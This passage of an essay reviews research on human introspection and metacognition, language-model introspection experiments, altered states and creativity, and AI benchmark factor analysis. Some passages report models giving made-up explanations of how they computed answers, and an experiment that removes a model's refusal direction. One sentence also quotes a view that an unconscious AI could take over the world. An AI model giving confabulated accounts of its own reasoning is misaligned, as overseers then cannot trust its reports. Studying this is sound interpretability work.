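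The results often contradict what people believe about themselves. Some participants who say beforehand that they think in words all the time report hardly any inner speech when sampled, so at least one of their two reports is wrong. In a 2008 study of 30 students, Heavey and Hurlburt found inner speech in about a quarter of the samples on average, and in none of the samples from some students. The sampled reports are more plausible because they depend less on memory and generalisation, but an interviewer can still influence them. Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel wrote a book about one woman's samples, *Describing Inner Experience?* (2007), and still disagreed about how far to believe her.

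Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) tested guided reporting against a known fact. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, they repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped the participant describe how she had chosen. With this help, participants detected the swap 80% of the time, compared with about 20% in earlier work by Johansson's group. The help made them spend longer thinking about the face they had chosen, so better memory may explain much of the improvement.

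### Measuring how well confidence tracks accuracy

Confidence is easier to study because researchers can mark the answers. Suppose a person has to say whether a faint light appeared on a screen, and it appears in half of 1,000 trials. Her performance on the task is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. If she answers yes in 84% of trials with a light and 16% of trials without one, the percentages convert to +1 and −1, so d′ is 2.0. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

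She also says after each answer whether she is sure. She gets about 841 answers right and 159 wrong, and is sure of 500 of the right ones. If her confidence used all the evidence behind her answers, she would also be sure of about 23 wrong ones. If she is instead sure of 42 wrong ones, she is sure of 59% of her right answers and 26% of her wrong ones. Someone whose confidence used all the evidence would produce these percentages with a d′ of only 1.4, so her meta-d′ is 1.4.

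Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her metacognitive efficiency, 1.4 ÷ 2.0 = 0.7. This adjusts for the difficulty of the task, since an easier task makes it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. The ratio also doesn't depend on how confident she is overall, so a cautious person and a boastful one can have the same score.

She could get a high ratio without inspecting her own mind. For example, she could base her confidence on how quickly she answered, and an observer with a stopwatch could judge her answers the same way. The measure is therefore better evidence about metacognition than about introspection.

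If metacognition is a single ability, people with high metacognitive efficiency on one task should also have it on others. In *Human Metacognition Across Domains* (2018), Rouault and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that efficiency correlated between different senses, but not between perception and memory. They warned that the studies might be too small to detect a correlation. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux and colleagues gave 181 people four tasks covering perception, two kinds of memory and executive function. People with high metacognitive efficiency on one task tended to have it on the others, which supports the idea of a general ability.

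Unreliable scores make it hard to tell whether metacognition is a general ability. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Current Methods for Measuring Metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and found that most gave poor agreement between two sessions with the same people. If that agreement were 0.4 for each of two tasks, even a perfect underlying correlation between the tasks would show up as 0.4. Low correlations therefore don't rule out a general ability. Scores that change so much between sessions are also not much use for describing an individual.

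Metacognition seems modestly linked to intelligence. *Beyond Intelligence* (2018), a meta-analysis by Ohtani and Hisasaka, reports a correlation of about 0.33 between the two, or 11% shared variance. Metacognition also helped predict school performance after they controlled for intelligence. But the analysis covers questionnaires and recordings of people thinking aloud as well as confidence ratings, so these results may not hold for metacognitive efficiency.

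The evidence that meditation improves introspection is mixed, although many traditions describe it as introspective training. Baird and colleagues (2014) found that two weeks of meditation training improved people's confidence judgements about memory, but not about perception, relative to a course on nutrition. Schmidt and colleagues (2019) reported that a body-focused form of meditation made metacognitive efficiency worse.

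*Interoceptive Awareness in Experienced Meditators* (Khalsa et al., 2008) checked people's reports of their own heartbeats against their actual heartbeats. Experienced meditators were no more accurate than other people, but they thought they were and found the task easier. Long practice can evidently increase confidence in introspection without improving its accuracy, at least for heartbeats. This weakens the case for treating expert meditators as authorities on the mind.

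### What would count as introspection in a language model

Language models learn from text in which people often describe their inner lives, so they can produce convincing introspective reports without any access to their own states. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly gave plausible reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with position.

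Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because its training taught it to is accurate but fails this condition.
3. The dependence is internal. A model that sees that it keeps writing about bread, and infers that something is wrong, is only reading its own output.
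4. The model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words. A push towards the word "love" could make a model finish "I am thinking about" with "love" without any such representation.

Lindsey tests the fourth condition only indirectly, and other researchers require less for introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They count this as a minimal case of introspection because a causal process connected the setting to the report. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a reply in which Song and colleagues showed that the model's answer followed the style of the text it had written, not the actual setting. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),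 models also predict their own temperature no better than they predict that of other models.

This dispute is partly about what the word "introspection" means. But anyone who wants to know whether introspection is a separate ability needs the stricter definition, because under the looser one a model could introspect just by reading well.

### Models compared with outsiders

The outsider test works well on AI models because researchers can choose outsiders that are almost identical to the model being tested. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of their reply to a given question. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The advantage disappeared for long replies and for predicting whether a user's hint would sway the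 answer. The model may have made its predictions by internally running through the start of its answer, which would be a form of private access but wouldn't require the model to represent its own states.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with no special training. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence each model was more likely to produce and asked it which was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Some of the comparison models differed from the tested model only in their random starting point.

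The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly. But the correlation between their answers and their own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and their answers predicted a similar model's probabilities just as well. The same happened when models chose the next word of a text, even in nonsense text with no correct choice. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. Sentence probabilities may also be too low-level to expect a model to report, since people can't report the activity of their neurons.

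### Planting a concept in a model's activity

Lindsey used a method that psychologists can't use on people, which was to put a known "thought" into the model and ask whether it noticed. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its internal activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activity for other words. What remains is a pattern that represents bread.
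3. Tell the model, in a new conversation, that researchers may inject thoughts into its activity, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the bread pattern to its activity while it processes the question and answers.
5. Repeat this without adding anything, to see how often the model gives a false alarm.

A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported detecting a thought, did so before writing the word for it, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials and had no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The 20% comes from the best combination of injection strength and position in the network, and Anthropic has since released several newer models, so it isn't a general success rate for Claude.

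Making a model more likely to say "bread" wouldn't by itself make it answer yes when asked about injected thoughts. Lindsey also found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions, which suggests the injected patterns didn't just make the model more likely to say yes to anything. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

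Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a choice blindness test. He inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own if he had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activity. This suggests that the model drew on its earlier internal state as well as the text, which the people with the swapped photographs mostly failed to do. The comparison slightly favors the model, because an irrelevant word is easier to spot than a similar face.

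### Detecting a thought without recognising it

Several groups repeated the injection experiment in 2026 with open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest open models on 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Alibaba's Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent replies but named the right concept in only 14%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 75% were "apple".

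The models' wrong guesses were unrelated to the concept, whereas partial access to it should have produced related guesses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, which is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of people. The controls also give reason for caution. With an injection, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question under the same settings, so part of the effect remains.

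Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect internal changes specifically. They added trials in which they left the model's activity unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both appeared to detect injections, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

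A general sensitivity to oddness would explain these results without any monitoring of internal states. Singh and colleagues compare this sensitivity to a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some total passes a threshold. But they acknowledge that a monitor could represent a state correctly without identifying its source. People also sometimes feel uneasy without knowing whether the cause is a thought or something in the room.

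Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detecting an injection and naming it depend on largely separate parts of the network. A model that had only learned to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its d′ was roughly zero. The ability to detect injections appeared after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

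That training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes one model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) looked for traces of detection in a model's internal probabilities, since its written answer may not reveal them. A low score can therefore mean that a model tends to avoid claiming an inner state, just as caution lowered GPT-4's score on the faux pas test.

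Injected patterns are artificial, so it matters whether the mechanisms that detect them also play a role in ordinary use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the parts of a model that detect anomalies also help it report signals that arise naturally inside it. The models in that study were trained specifically for this task, so the result may not apply to models without that training.

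### Representations that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which parts of its own activity a model can report. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that, on average across a thousand texts, makes Claude more likely to say that word, now or later. They call the collection of these patterns the J-space. A pattern can be active while Claude writes about something else, so the J-space differs from a prediction of the next word.

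In one test, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. The soccer pattern was active just before Claude answered "soccer", and when the researchers replaced it with the rugby pattern, Claude answered "rugby". They then split the representation of each concept into the parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part brought the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% for the outside part, even though the outside part made up about 93% of the representation.

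Some of this is true by construction, since the team looked for patterns that lead to words and then showed that they do. In the injected-thought version, the team also began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected something, so the experiment tested only whether Claude could name a concept.

The results on reasoning are less circular. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt that asked about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" became active although the word never appeared, and replacing it with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the J-space's most active contents were removed, Claude remained fluent and could recall simple facts, but its multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. The contents Claude can report therefore overlap heavily with those it uses to reason.

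After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space, Claude still continued a Spanish passage in Spanish, but when they asked it to name the language, it answered "French". Grammar and fluent writing mostly bypass the J-space. This may be why Song and colleagues found that models had no privileged access to their own grammatical knowledge, though they tested different models. People also speak grammatically without being able to explain how they do it.

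### Whether introspection belongs to intelligence

It's reasonable to count metacognition as part of human intelligence. It overlaps only modestly with IQ, it helps to predict school performance, and it's useful to know when one is likely to be wrong. The weakest part of the case is the evidence that it's a single, stable ability. The case for introspection in the narrower sense is weaker, because Hurlburt's method takes days per person and there is no standard test that large samples could take alongside an IQ test. The intrapersonal tests that Visser and colleagues used don't fill this gap, because they didn't check reports against momentary mental states. Pearce is right that IQ tests leave introspection out, but nobody has shown how much that omission matters.

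Current models have some access to their own states, but it is narrow and unreliable, and it doesn't yet behave like a single ability. Lindsey found that different introspective tasks were most sensitive to injections at different depths of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best overall, but among the other models, success at detecting injected thoughts didn't closely follow general capability. A single introspection score would therefore hide differences between introspective tasks, and it would partly reflect how developers trained the model to talk about itself.

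These findings don't settle whether a model is conscious, as Anthropic says of its own results. A fuel gauge accurately shows how full a tank is and presumably feels nothing, while a person who is wrong about what she sees at the edge of her vision still has a visual experience. Pearce could accept all the findings about Claude and still maintain that it experiences nothing. If by introspection he means the inspection of conscious experience, accurate reports can't establish it in a machine, and they can't fully establish it in another person either. If he means accurate access to one's own states, researchers can test for it, and some machines have a small degree of it.

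## Altered states of consciousness as a part of intelligence

Pearce also wants intelligence to include solving problems in states of consciousness other than ordinary waking. An *altered state* is a marked, temporary change in the overall pattern of consciousness, as in dreaming, trance, deep meditation or psychedelic experience. IQ tests are designed for people who are awake and sober, so they leave these states out.

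The claim that altered states belong to intelligence could mean at least three things:

- The practical claim is that altered states help people solve ordinary problems, such as designing a building.
- The evidence claim is that altered states provide facts about the mind that nobody could learn in any other way.
- The skill claim is that entering such states, thinking well in them and moving between them is itself a form of intelligence.

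The practical claim, that altered states help people solve problems, is the easiest to test, but it gives the least support to Pearce's view that these states are part of intelligence. Coffee also helps with problem-solving, but people don't consider it a component of intelligence.

Pearce mostly means the other two claims. He denies that psychedelic drugs are "the royal route to wisdom" and points out that plants make such chemicals to scramble the minds of animals that might eat them. He argues that ordinary waking consciousness happened to suit life on the African savannah, so we shouldn't assume it's the best state for understanding everything.

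In one thought experiment, all the members of a tribe have been blind from birth. One of them takes a drug that gives him visual experiences, and he insists they are profoundly important. The others think he is psychotic, because he still can't detect anything in front of him. Sighted readers know he is right about how important visual experience can be.

But they know this only because their own vision gives them information about the world. A tribesman whose drug gave him an overwhelming but worthless experience would sound the same. The fable shows that strange states might matter, but it gives the tribe no way to tell which ones do. Pearce answers that experiences are physical events, so anyone who knows nothing about them is ignorant of part of the world. That's a good reason to study altered states if someone can find a reliable way to do it.

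### Tart's state-specific sciences

In *States of Consciousness and State-Specific Sciences* (1972), the American psychologist Charles Tart describes a person on LSD who tells an investigator that the two of them are one and that there are no separate selves. The investigator records that the person has a confused sense of identity. Each thinks the other is missing something obvious, and Tart compares them to scientists with rival theories who can no longer communicate.

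Tart proposed training scientists to enter a particular state of consciousness, make observations and build theories while in it, and check each other's work. They would follow the usual rules of science, including logical theories and testable predictions. A prediction could be entirely about experience, such as that one kind of experience will follow another under stated conditions. Tart accepted that outsiders might not understand the results, but said that he couldn't walk into a physics laboratory and confirm what the physicists had seen either.

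The comparison with physics is limited because people who don't understand physics can still see that an eclipse happens when predicted, whereas a group that agrees only about its inner experiences can't show outsiders anything similar. Tart also warned that in many altered states people feel they are perceiving the truth directly, so they lose interest in checking it. He added that one person's illusion can spread to others in the same state, whose agreement then looks like independent confirmation.

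The American doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes gave an example of false certainty in 1870. Under ether, he believed he had grasped the key to all the mysteries of philosophy, and he wrote it down. When he recovered, he read, "A strong smell of turpentine prevails throughout."

Tart could reply that the sentence might make sense again under ether. Researchers could test this by giving ether to several people who had never heard the story and asking them to choose the profound sentence from a list of equally odd ones. If they kept choosing Holmes's, a sober researcher could verify the agreement without understanding the sentence.

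Tart wrote in 1972 that nobody had yet established a state-specific science. FindCenter's *Future Psychenauts with Charles T. Tart*, which introduces a later interview with him, still describes the ambition as "not yet realized".

### How common altered states are

In *Religion, Altered States of Consciousness, and Social Change* (1973), the anthropologist Erika Bourguignon reported that 437 of 488 societies, or 90%, had at least one institutionalised altered state, meaning one that the culture recognises and gives a set form. The share ranged from 80% around the Mediterranean to 97% among the native peoples of North America. She counted societies rather than people, so a society qualified even if only a few specialists went into trance. The survey covers trance and spirit possession in general, so it isn't evidence that drug use was common.

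The anthropologist Michael Winkelman thinks altered states spread because they were useful. In *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* (2021), he and Rodríguez Arce argue that early humans who ate psychedelic mushrooms coped better with distress, formed closer bonds and made better group decisions. They suggest that ritual leaders took psychedelics for inspiration about events with no known cause, because the drugs make people connect ideas they would normally keep apart.

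This argument relies heavily on applying modern findings to prehistoric humans. Nobody knows how often early humans ate the mushrooms, or whether those who did left more descendants. Most of the proposed benefits are also social or medical, and a ritual can bring people together without improving their thinking.

Manvir Singh, another anthropologist, explains the same practices without assuming that they improve thinking. In *The Cultural Evolution of Shamanism* (2018), he starts from people's wish to control things like illness and the weather. They more readily believe that someone can do this if that person convulses and speaks in a spirit's voice than if they seem like an ordinary neighbour. Each society keeps the performances that convince people, so trance could become nearly universal even if it never improved diagnosis.

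Singh also doubts that psychedelic use was ancient and widespread. In *Shamanism* (2025), he argues that the well-documented traditions are concentrated in the Americas and often differ from modern psychedelic therapy. For example, the healer, rather than the patient, might take the drug to find out which sorcerer had caused an illness. Some of this use is certainly old. Archaeologists have found peyote in Texas that dates from nearly 6,000 years ago and still contains mescaline, but human brains had reached their modern size long before then.

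The popularity of a practice is weak evidence that it improves thinking. Bloodletting was popular for centuries, and it mostly harmed patients. To decide between Winkelman and Singh on this point, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of shamans' advice before and after a trance. They can't do this with Bourguignon's survey, because it recorded whether trance existed but not how the advice turned out.

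### Psychedelics and creative thinking

In 1966 Willis Harman and colleagues gave mescaline to 27 professionals, including engineers and architects, who had brought problems from their own work. Several produced designs that they or their clients later used. This was a good kind of outcome to measure because clients could judge the designs without taking mescaline themselves. But the study had no control group, and the participants had been led to expect that they would become more creative. *Multimodal creativity assessments following acute and sustained microdosing of lysergic acid diethylamide* (2024) warns that studies from this period generally lacked rigour.

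Mason, Kuypers and colleagues (2021), in *Spontaneous and deliberate creative cognition during and after psilocybin exposure*, randomly gave 60 people either a placebo or psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. The dose was about 12 milligrams for someone weighing 70 kilograms. About two hours later, participants took a picture test in which they had to find the one correct link between several pictures, and then suggest as many other links as possible. They also listed uses for household objects. They took new versions of both tests a week later. The table gives average changes from their scores before the drug:

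| | Psilocybin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **During the drug's effects** | | |
| Correct picture links | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| Other picture links suggested | −2.7 | +4.2 |
| Uses listed for objects | −6.6 | −1.9 |
| **A week later** | | |
| Correct picture links | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Uses that were new to the participant | +2.3 | +0.5 |

Psilocybin made people worse at finding the right answer and at producing ideas. Their ideas were also no more original after Mason and colleagues adjusted for the smaller number of ideas. Yet the psilocybin group rated themselves about 1.8 standard deviations higher than the other group on having had original thoughts and profound insights, which is the kind of false certainty that Tart warned about.

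The increase in new ideas a week later is the best result for the practical claim, but it's fairly weak evidence. It was one of 16 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result that strong among them. Participants also decided for themselves which ideas were new to them, and most had presumably worked out whether they had taken psilocybin, so their expectations could have affected the count.

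Mason and colleagues suggest that timed tests may miss spontaneous insight, which doesn't arrive on demand. This is plausible, but their study's only evidence for such insights is the participants' own ratings. Researchers could show that the insights were real by recording them during the session and having sober experts judge them without knowing who had taken the drug.

In *LSD and creativity*, Wießner, Falchi, Maia and colleagues (2022) gave 24 people LSD on one occasion and a placebo on another. On LSD, their answers were more novel, surprising and original but less useful, and they did worse on problems with a single correct solution. The originality result conflicts with Mason's, perhaps because the drugs, doses and tasks differed.

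Performance at finding correct solutions fell in both experiments. *Ayahuasca enhances creative divergent thinking while decreasing conventional convergent thinking* (Kuypers, Riba and colleagues, 2016) also reports a fall, in a field study that tested people before and during ceremonies with the Amazonian drink ayahuasca. The study had no placebo group, but practice can't explain the fall, because it would normally have raised the second score.

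Someone might be able to collect strange ideas on LSD and pick out the good ones when sober. None of these experiments tested whether this produces better finished work than spending the same time sober.

They also used fairly mild states. In *Do Psychedelics Boost Creativity?*, Wießner told Lucid News that the team chose 50 micrograms of LSD so that participants could still understand the instructions and stay focused. Many recreational users take at least twice as much. Standard tests are therefore hardest to give in the states that interest Pearce most.

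### Sleep onset and dreams

Thomas Edison supposedly napped with metal balls in his hand so that they would fall and wake him as he dozed off. Lacaux and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Sleep Onset Is a Creative Sweet Spot*. They gave 103 people number problems and a slow, step-by-step method for solving them, without mentioning that the second step always matched the final answer. Those who hadn't spotted this shortcut then rested for 20 minutes in a dark room, holding an object, and went back to the problems.

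A hidden shortcut in a task is a good test of insight because people suddenly become much faster when they find it. In one study, 83% of the 24 people who drifted briefly into the lightest stage of sleep went on to find the shortcut, compared with about 30% of those who stayed awake and only 2 of the 14 who reached the next stage of sleep. But the researchers couldn't assign people to a stage of sleep, so the light sleepers may have differed in other ways, such as how relaxed or tired they were.

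Löwe and colleagues (2025) later found a different pattern. They gave 90 people a task with a hidden colour clue, followed by a 20-minute nap. Of those who reached the second stage of sleep, 86% found the clue, compared with 64% of those who reached only the lightest stage and 56% of those who stayed awake. Together, the two studies suggest that a nap can help with insight, but their results differ on which stage of sleep is responsible. In both, people found the answer after waking up, so neither shows anyone reasoning in an altered state.

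Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, come closer to that. In *Real-Time Dialogue Between Experimenters and Dreamers During REM Sleep* (2021), Konkoly and colleagues asked sleeping people simple questions, such as what 8 minus 6 is. The dreamers replied with eye movements or facial twitches agreed on beforehand. Of 158 attempts during confirmed lucid dreams, 29 got a correct reply, 5 a wrong one and 28 an unclear one, and the rest got no reply. So 85% of the clear answers were correct, but dreamers gave one in only about a fifth of the attempts.

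Konkoly and colleagues (2026) later used harder problems in *Creative Problem-Solving After Experimentally Provoking Dreams of Unsolved Puzzles During REM Sleep*. Twenty people with experience of lucid dreaming worked on puzzles, each with its own soundtrack. While the participants were in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, the researchers played the soundtracks of half their unsolved puzzles. The next day, participants solved 42% of the puzzles that had appeared in their dreams and 17% of the others.

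This is encouraging for the practical claim, but people may dream most about the puzzles they are already closest to solving. The soundtracks are a better test because the researchers chose which ones to play. Twelve of the twenty participants dreamed more about the puzzles whose soundtracks were played, and those twelve also solved more of them. Picking out those twelve afterwards weakens the comparison because it leaves out people for whom the method didn't work.

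Dream research better supports the evidence claim. People's eyes move smoothly when they follow a moving object, but in small jumps when they only imagine one. LaBerge, Baird and Zimbardo (2018) asked lucid dreamers to follow their own moving thumb in a dream, and recorded smooth eye movements. In this respect, dreaming is more like seeing than imagining. The researchers could learn this only because someone carried out the task inside a dream, but anyone can check the recording. The study shows that altered states can supply new evidence about the mind without scientists having to enter those states themselves, as Tart wanted them to.

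### Messages that only people on LSD can read

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson has proposed a test on which people in an altered state should do better than sober people. *How to secretly communicate with people on LSD* (2015), on his blog Qualia Computing, describes moving images with messages that are hard for sober people to see. Many psychedelics produce tracers, trails that bright objects seem to leave behind. If a video lights up small pieces of a word in turn, the pieces may stay visible long enough for someone with strong tracers to read the whole word.

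*Non-Ordinary States of Consciousness Contest* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2023) reports the results of a competition to make such videos. A panel from the network of Gómez-Emilsson's research institute thought that three entries worked, and estimated that the winning video required about 100 to 150 micrograms of LSD. He calls this the first clear demonstration of a "perceptual computational advantage" of psychedelic states.

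A hidden word makes a good test because people other than the test-taker know the right answer. But the panel knew that the videos were supposed to contain messages, and the contest had no sober control group with the same incentive to find them. Some judges could also see the messages when sober once they knew what to look for. A stricter test would hide a random word in each person's video, pay for correct answers and compare people on LSD with people on a placebo.

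Even if the effect is real, the advantage is fairly narrow. A well-known picture looks like Albert Einstein from close up and like Marilyn Monroe when blurred. A short-sighted person who takes off her glasses will see Monroe before anyone else, but few people would say this makes her more intelligent. Ordinary software can do the decoding too. The artist behind the two best entries says that one of them becomes readable if a video editor overlays 60 successive frames, or about two seconds of film.

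### What a new component of intelligence would need

To show that thinking in altered states is a skill, researchers need a test that ranks people in much the same order when they retake it, with answers that someone in an ordinary state can mark. The experiments on psychedelics and sleep mostly compare group averages, so they don't show whether some people are consistently better at it than others.

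Hypnosis comes closest to meeting these requirements. Standard scales record how many suggestions a person responds to, for example that her arm is too stiff to bend. Piccione, Hilgard and Zimbardo (1989) retested 50 former Stanford students after 25 years and found a correlation of 0.71 between the old and new scores, so the differences between people are very stable. But psychologists disagree about whether hypnosis is an altered state, and responding to a suggestion isn't the same as solving a problem.

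People may also be able to learn to function on psychedelics. *Unifying Theories of Psychedelic Drug Effects* (2018) reports that the drugs impair working memory and attention less often in people with long experience of them. These people may have developed a skill, but the difference could also arise because people who cope badly stop taking the drugs, leaving more resilient people among the experienced users.

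To test the skill claim properly, researchers would need to give the same people checkable problems in several states, such as lucid dreaming, meditation and a moderate dose of LSD, and repeat the procedure months later. If the people who did well in one state also did well in the others, and ordinary IQ didn't explain why, there would be a case for a new component of intelligence. I don't know of any study that has done this.

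Defenders could object that this plan already favours one state of mind. In a later book chapter, *State-Specific Sciences*, Tart calls the ordinary state a "specialized tool" and argues that science has so far confined itself to it. On this view, giving someone on LSD a standard creativity test is a bit like giving an IQ test in a language the person barely speaks. Memory research gives this view some support, as Goodwin and colleagues (1969) found that people who had learned material while drunk remembered some of it better when drunk again than when sober.

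So low scores on ordinary tests don't prove that people in altered states are thinking badly, but they aren't evidence of thinking well either. Defenders of these states still need a test that suits the state and has a result others can verify. The hidden words and my turpentine experiment would meet both requirements.

### Whether digital computers could explore altered states

Pearce thinks that digital computers can't explore altered states. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020), he summarises full-spectrum superintelligence as "Turing plus Shulgin". Alan Turing stands for formal reasoning. Alexander Shulgin was a chemist who created many psychedelic drugs and tried them himself.

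The argument depends on binding, the first of Pearce's six criteria. When a person watches a dog run past, different parts of her brain process its colour, shape and movement, but she experiences one dog. Pearce's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human experience is unified in this way.
2. Separate parts don't become a single mind just by exchanging signals. Over a billion people in China could exchange messages without forming one giant mind.
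3. If neurons were separate parts in the ordinary, classical sense, they couldn't form a single mind either. Pearce therefore conjectures that the brain unites them through quantum superposition, in which a system is in a combination of several possible states at once.
4. Digital computers work only because their parts don't combine in this way.
5. So a digital computer has no unified experience, and no altered states to explore.

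Pearce acknowledges that the third step is far from mainstream. Superpositions break down when a system interacts with its surroundings, which happens quickly in the warm, wet brain. Pearce cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that large-scale superpositions in the brain would disappear within 10⁻¹³ seconds. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, which is ten billion times longer. Pearce replies that experience consists of a rapid sequence of these short-lived states, and that signals from the senses select which ones occur.

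Qualia Computing's *David Pearce on the “Schrodinger’s Neurons Conjecture”* presents this idea as testable, since interferometry, an extremely sensitive technique, could in principle detect the superpositions. A clear negative result would count heavily against Pearce. Even if the superpositions were found, he would still have to show that they make experience unified.

Functionalists reject the second step. They think a mental state is defined by what it does, so a system whose parts exchange signals in the right way would have a unified mind, whatever it was made of. The philosopher David Chalmers supports a similar conclusion by imagining that surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She would still say that she saw a vivid, unified world. If her experience were fading, she would be wrong about it while her reasoning was otherwise normal,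 which Chalmers finds very implausible.

Pearce would deny that chips could do exactly the same job, because he thinks binding gives brains abilities that classical computers can't match in practice, such as modelling a changing environment in real time. The evidence since 2012 is mostly against him on this. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, although they work in limited areas and sometimes need human help.

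He could respond that a self-driving taxi steers well and experiences nothing. If so, the unity he cares about isn't necessary for performance, and no performance test can show whether a machine has it. Similarly, a language model's convincing description of an LSD trip doesn't show that the model has entered a new state.

Even if Pearce is right that computers have no experience, they could still study altered states without experiencing them. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian vision scientist who was completely colour-blind, understood a great deal about colour vision from experiments and other people's reports, though he said he would never know what colour was like. An AI system could similarly compare thousands of reports and brain recordings, and might notice patterns that people had missed.

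Gómez-Emilsson accepts part of this point. In a comment on Pearce's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he distinguishes full-spectrum intelligence from causal power and says that an AI with no conscious experience could still "take over the world".

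## Whether AI benchmark scores reduce to one number

Spearman tested whether pupils who did well in one school subject also did well in others. Researchers have run the same test on AI models, using benchmarks instead of subjects, and models that do well on one benchmark mostly do well on the others. Nearly all of these studies, which range from 19 to 4,395 models, report one large general factor. Researchers disagree about how much this factor leaves out and what causes it. Its causes are probably quite different from those of *g* in people.

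### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

People who take an IQ test all answer much the same questions, but AI models are rarely tested on the same set of benchmarks. Benchmarks from 2019 are too easy to separate new models, and older models would score close to zero on the newest ones. Epoch AI designed its index to compare models even when they were tested on different benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), from Epoch and Google DeepMind, explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

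The method gives each model one number for its capability, *C*. It gives each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope describes how fast scores rise around that point, and it is steeper when the questions are more similar in difficulty.

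Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues fix one by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense in language, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, so its expected score on WinoGrande is σ(1.60), or 83%. Now suppose that a much harder benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4. GPT-4's expected score there is σ(4 × (1.60 − 2.5)) = σ(−3.6), or about 3%. The same sums for two later models give:

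| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 10 percentage points on one benchmark and by 62 on another, although the gap in capability is the same. Raw scores therefore don't reliably show how far apart two models are in capability.

In practice, the scores are known, and the capabilities, difficulties and slopes are estimated from them. Ho and colleagues started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and used a computer to find the values that best reproduced those scores. The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models and benchmarks link them. Epoch's published index uses the same method with different units, in which GPT-6 Astra scores 166.

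The formula assumes that one number describes a model. Ho and colleagues used one number because it was the simplest thing to try, but they don't believe the assumption. One of their section headings reads "AI capabilities cannot be fully described by a single number".

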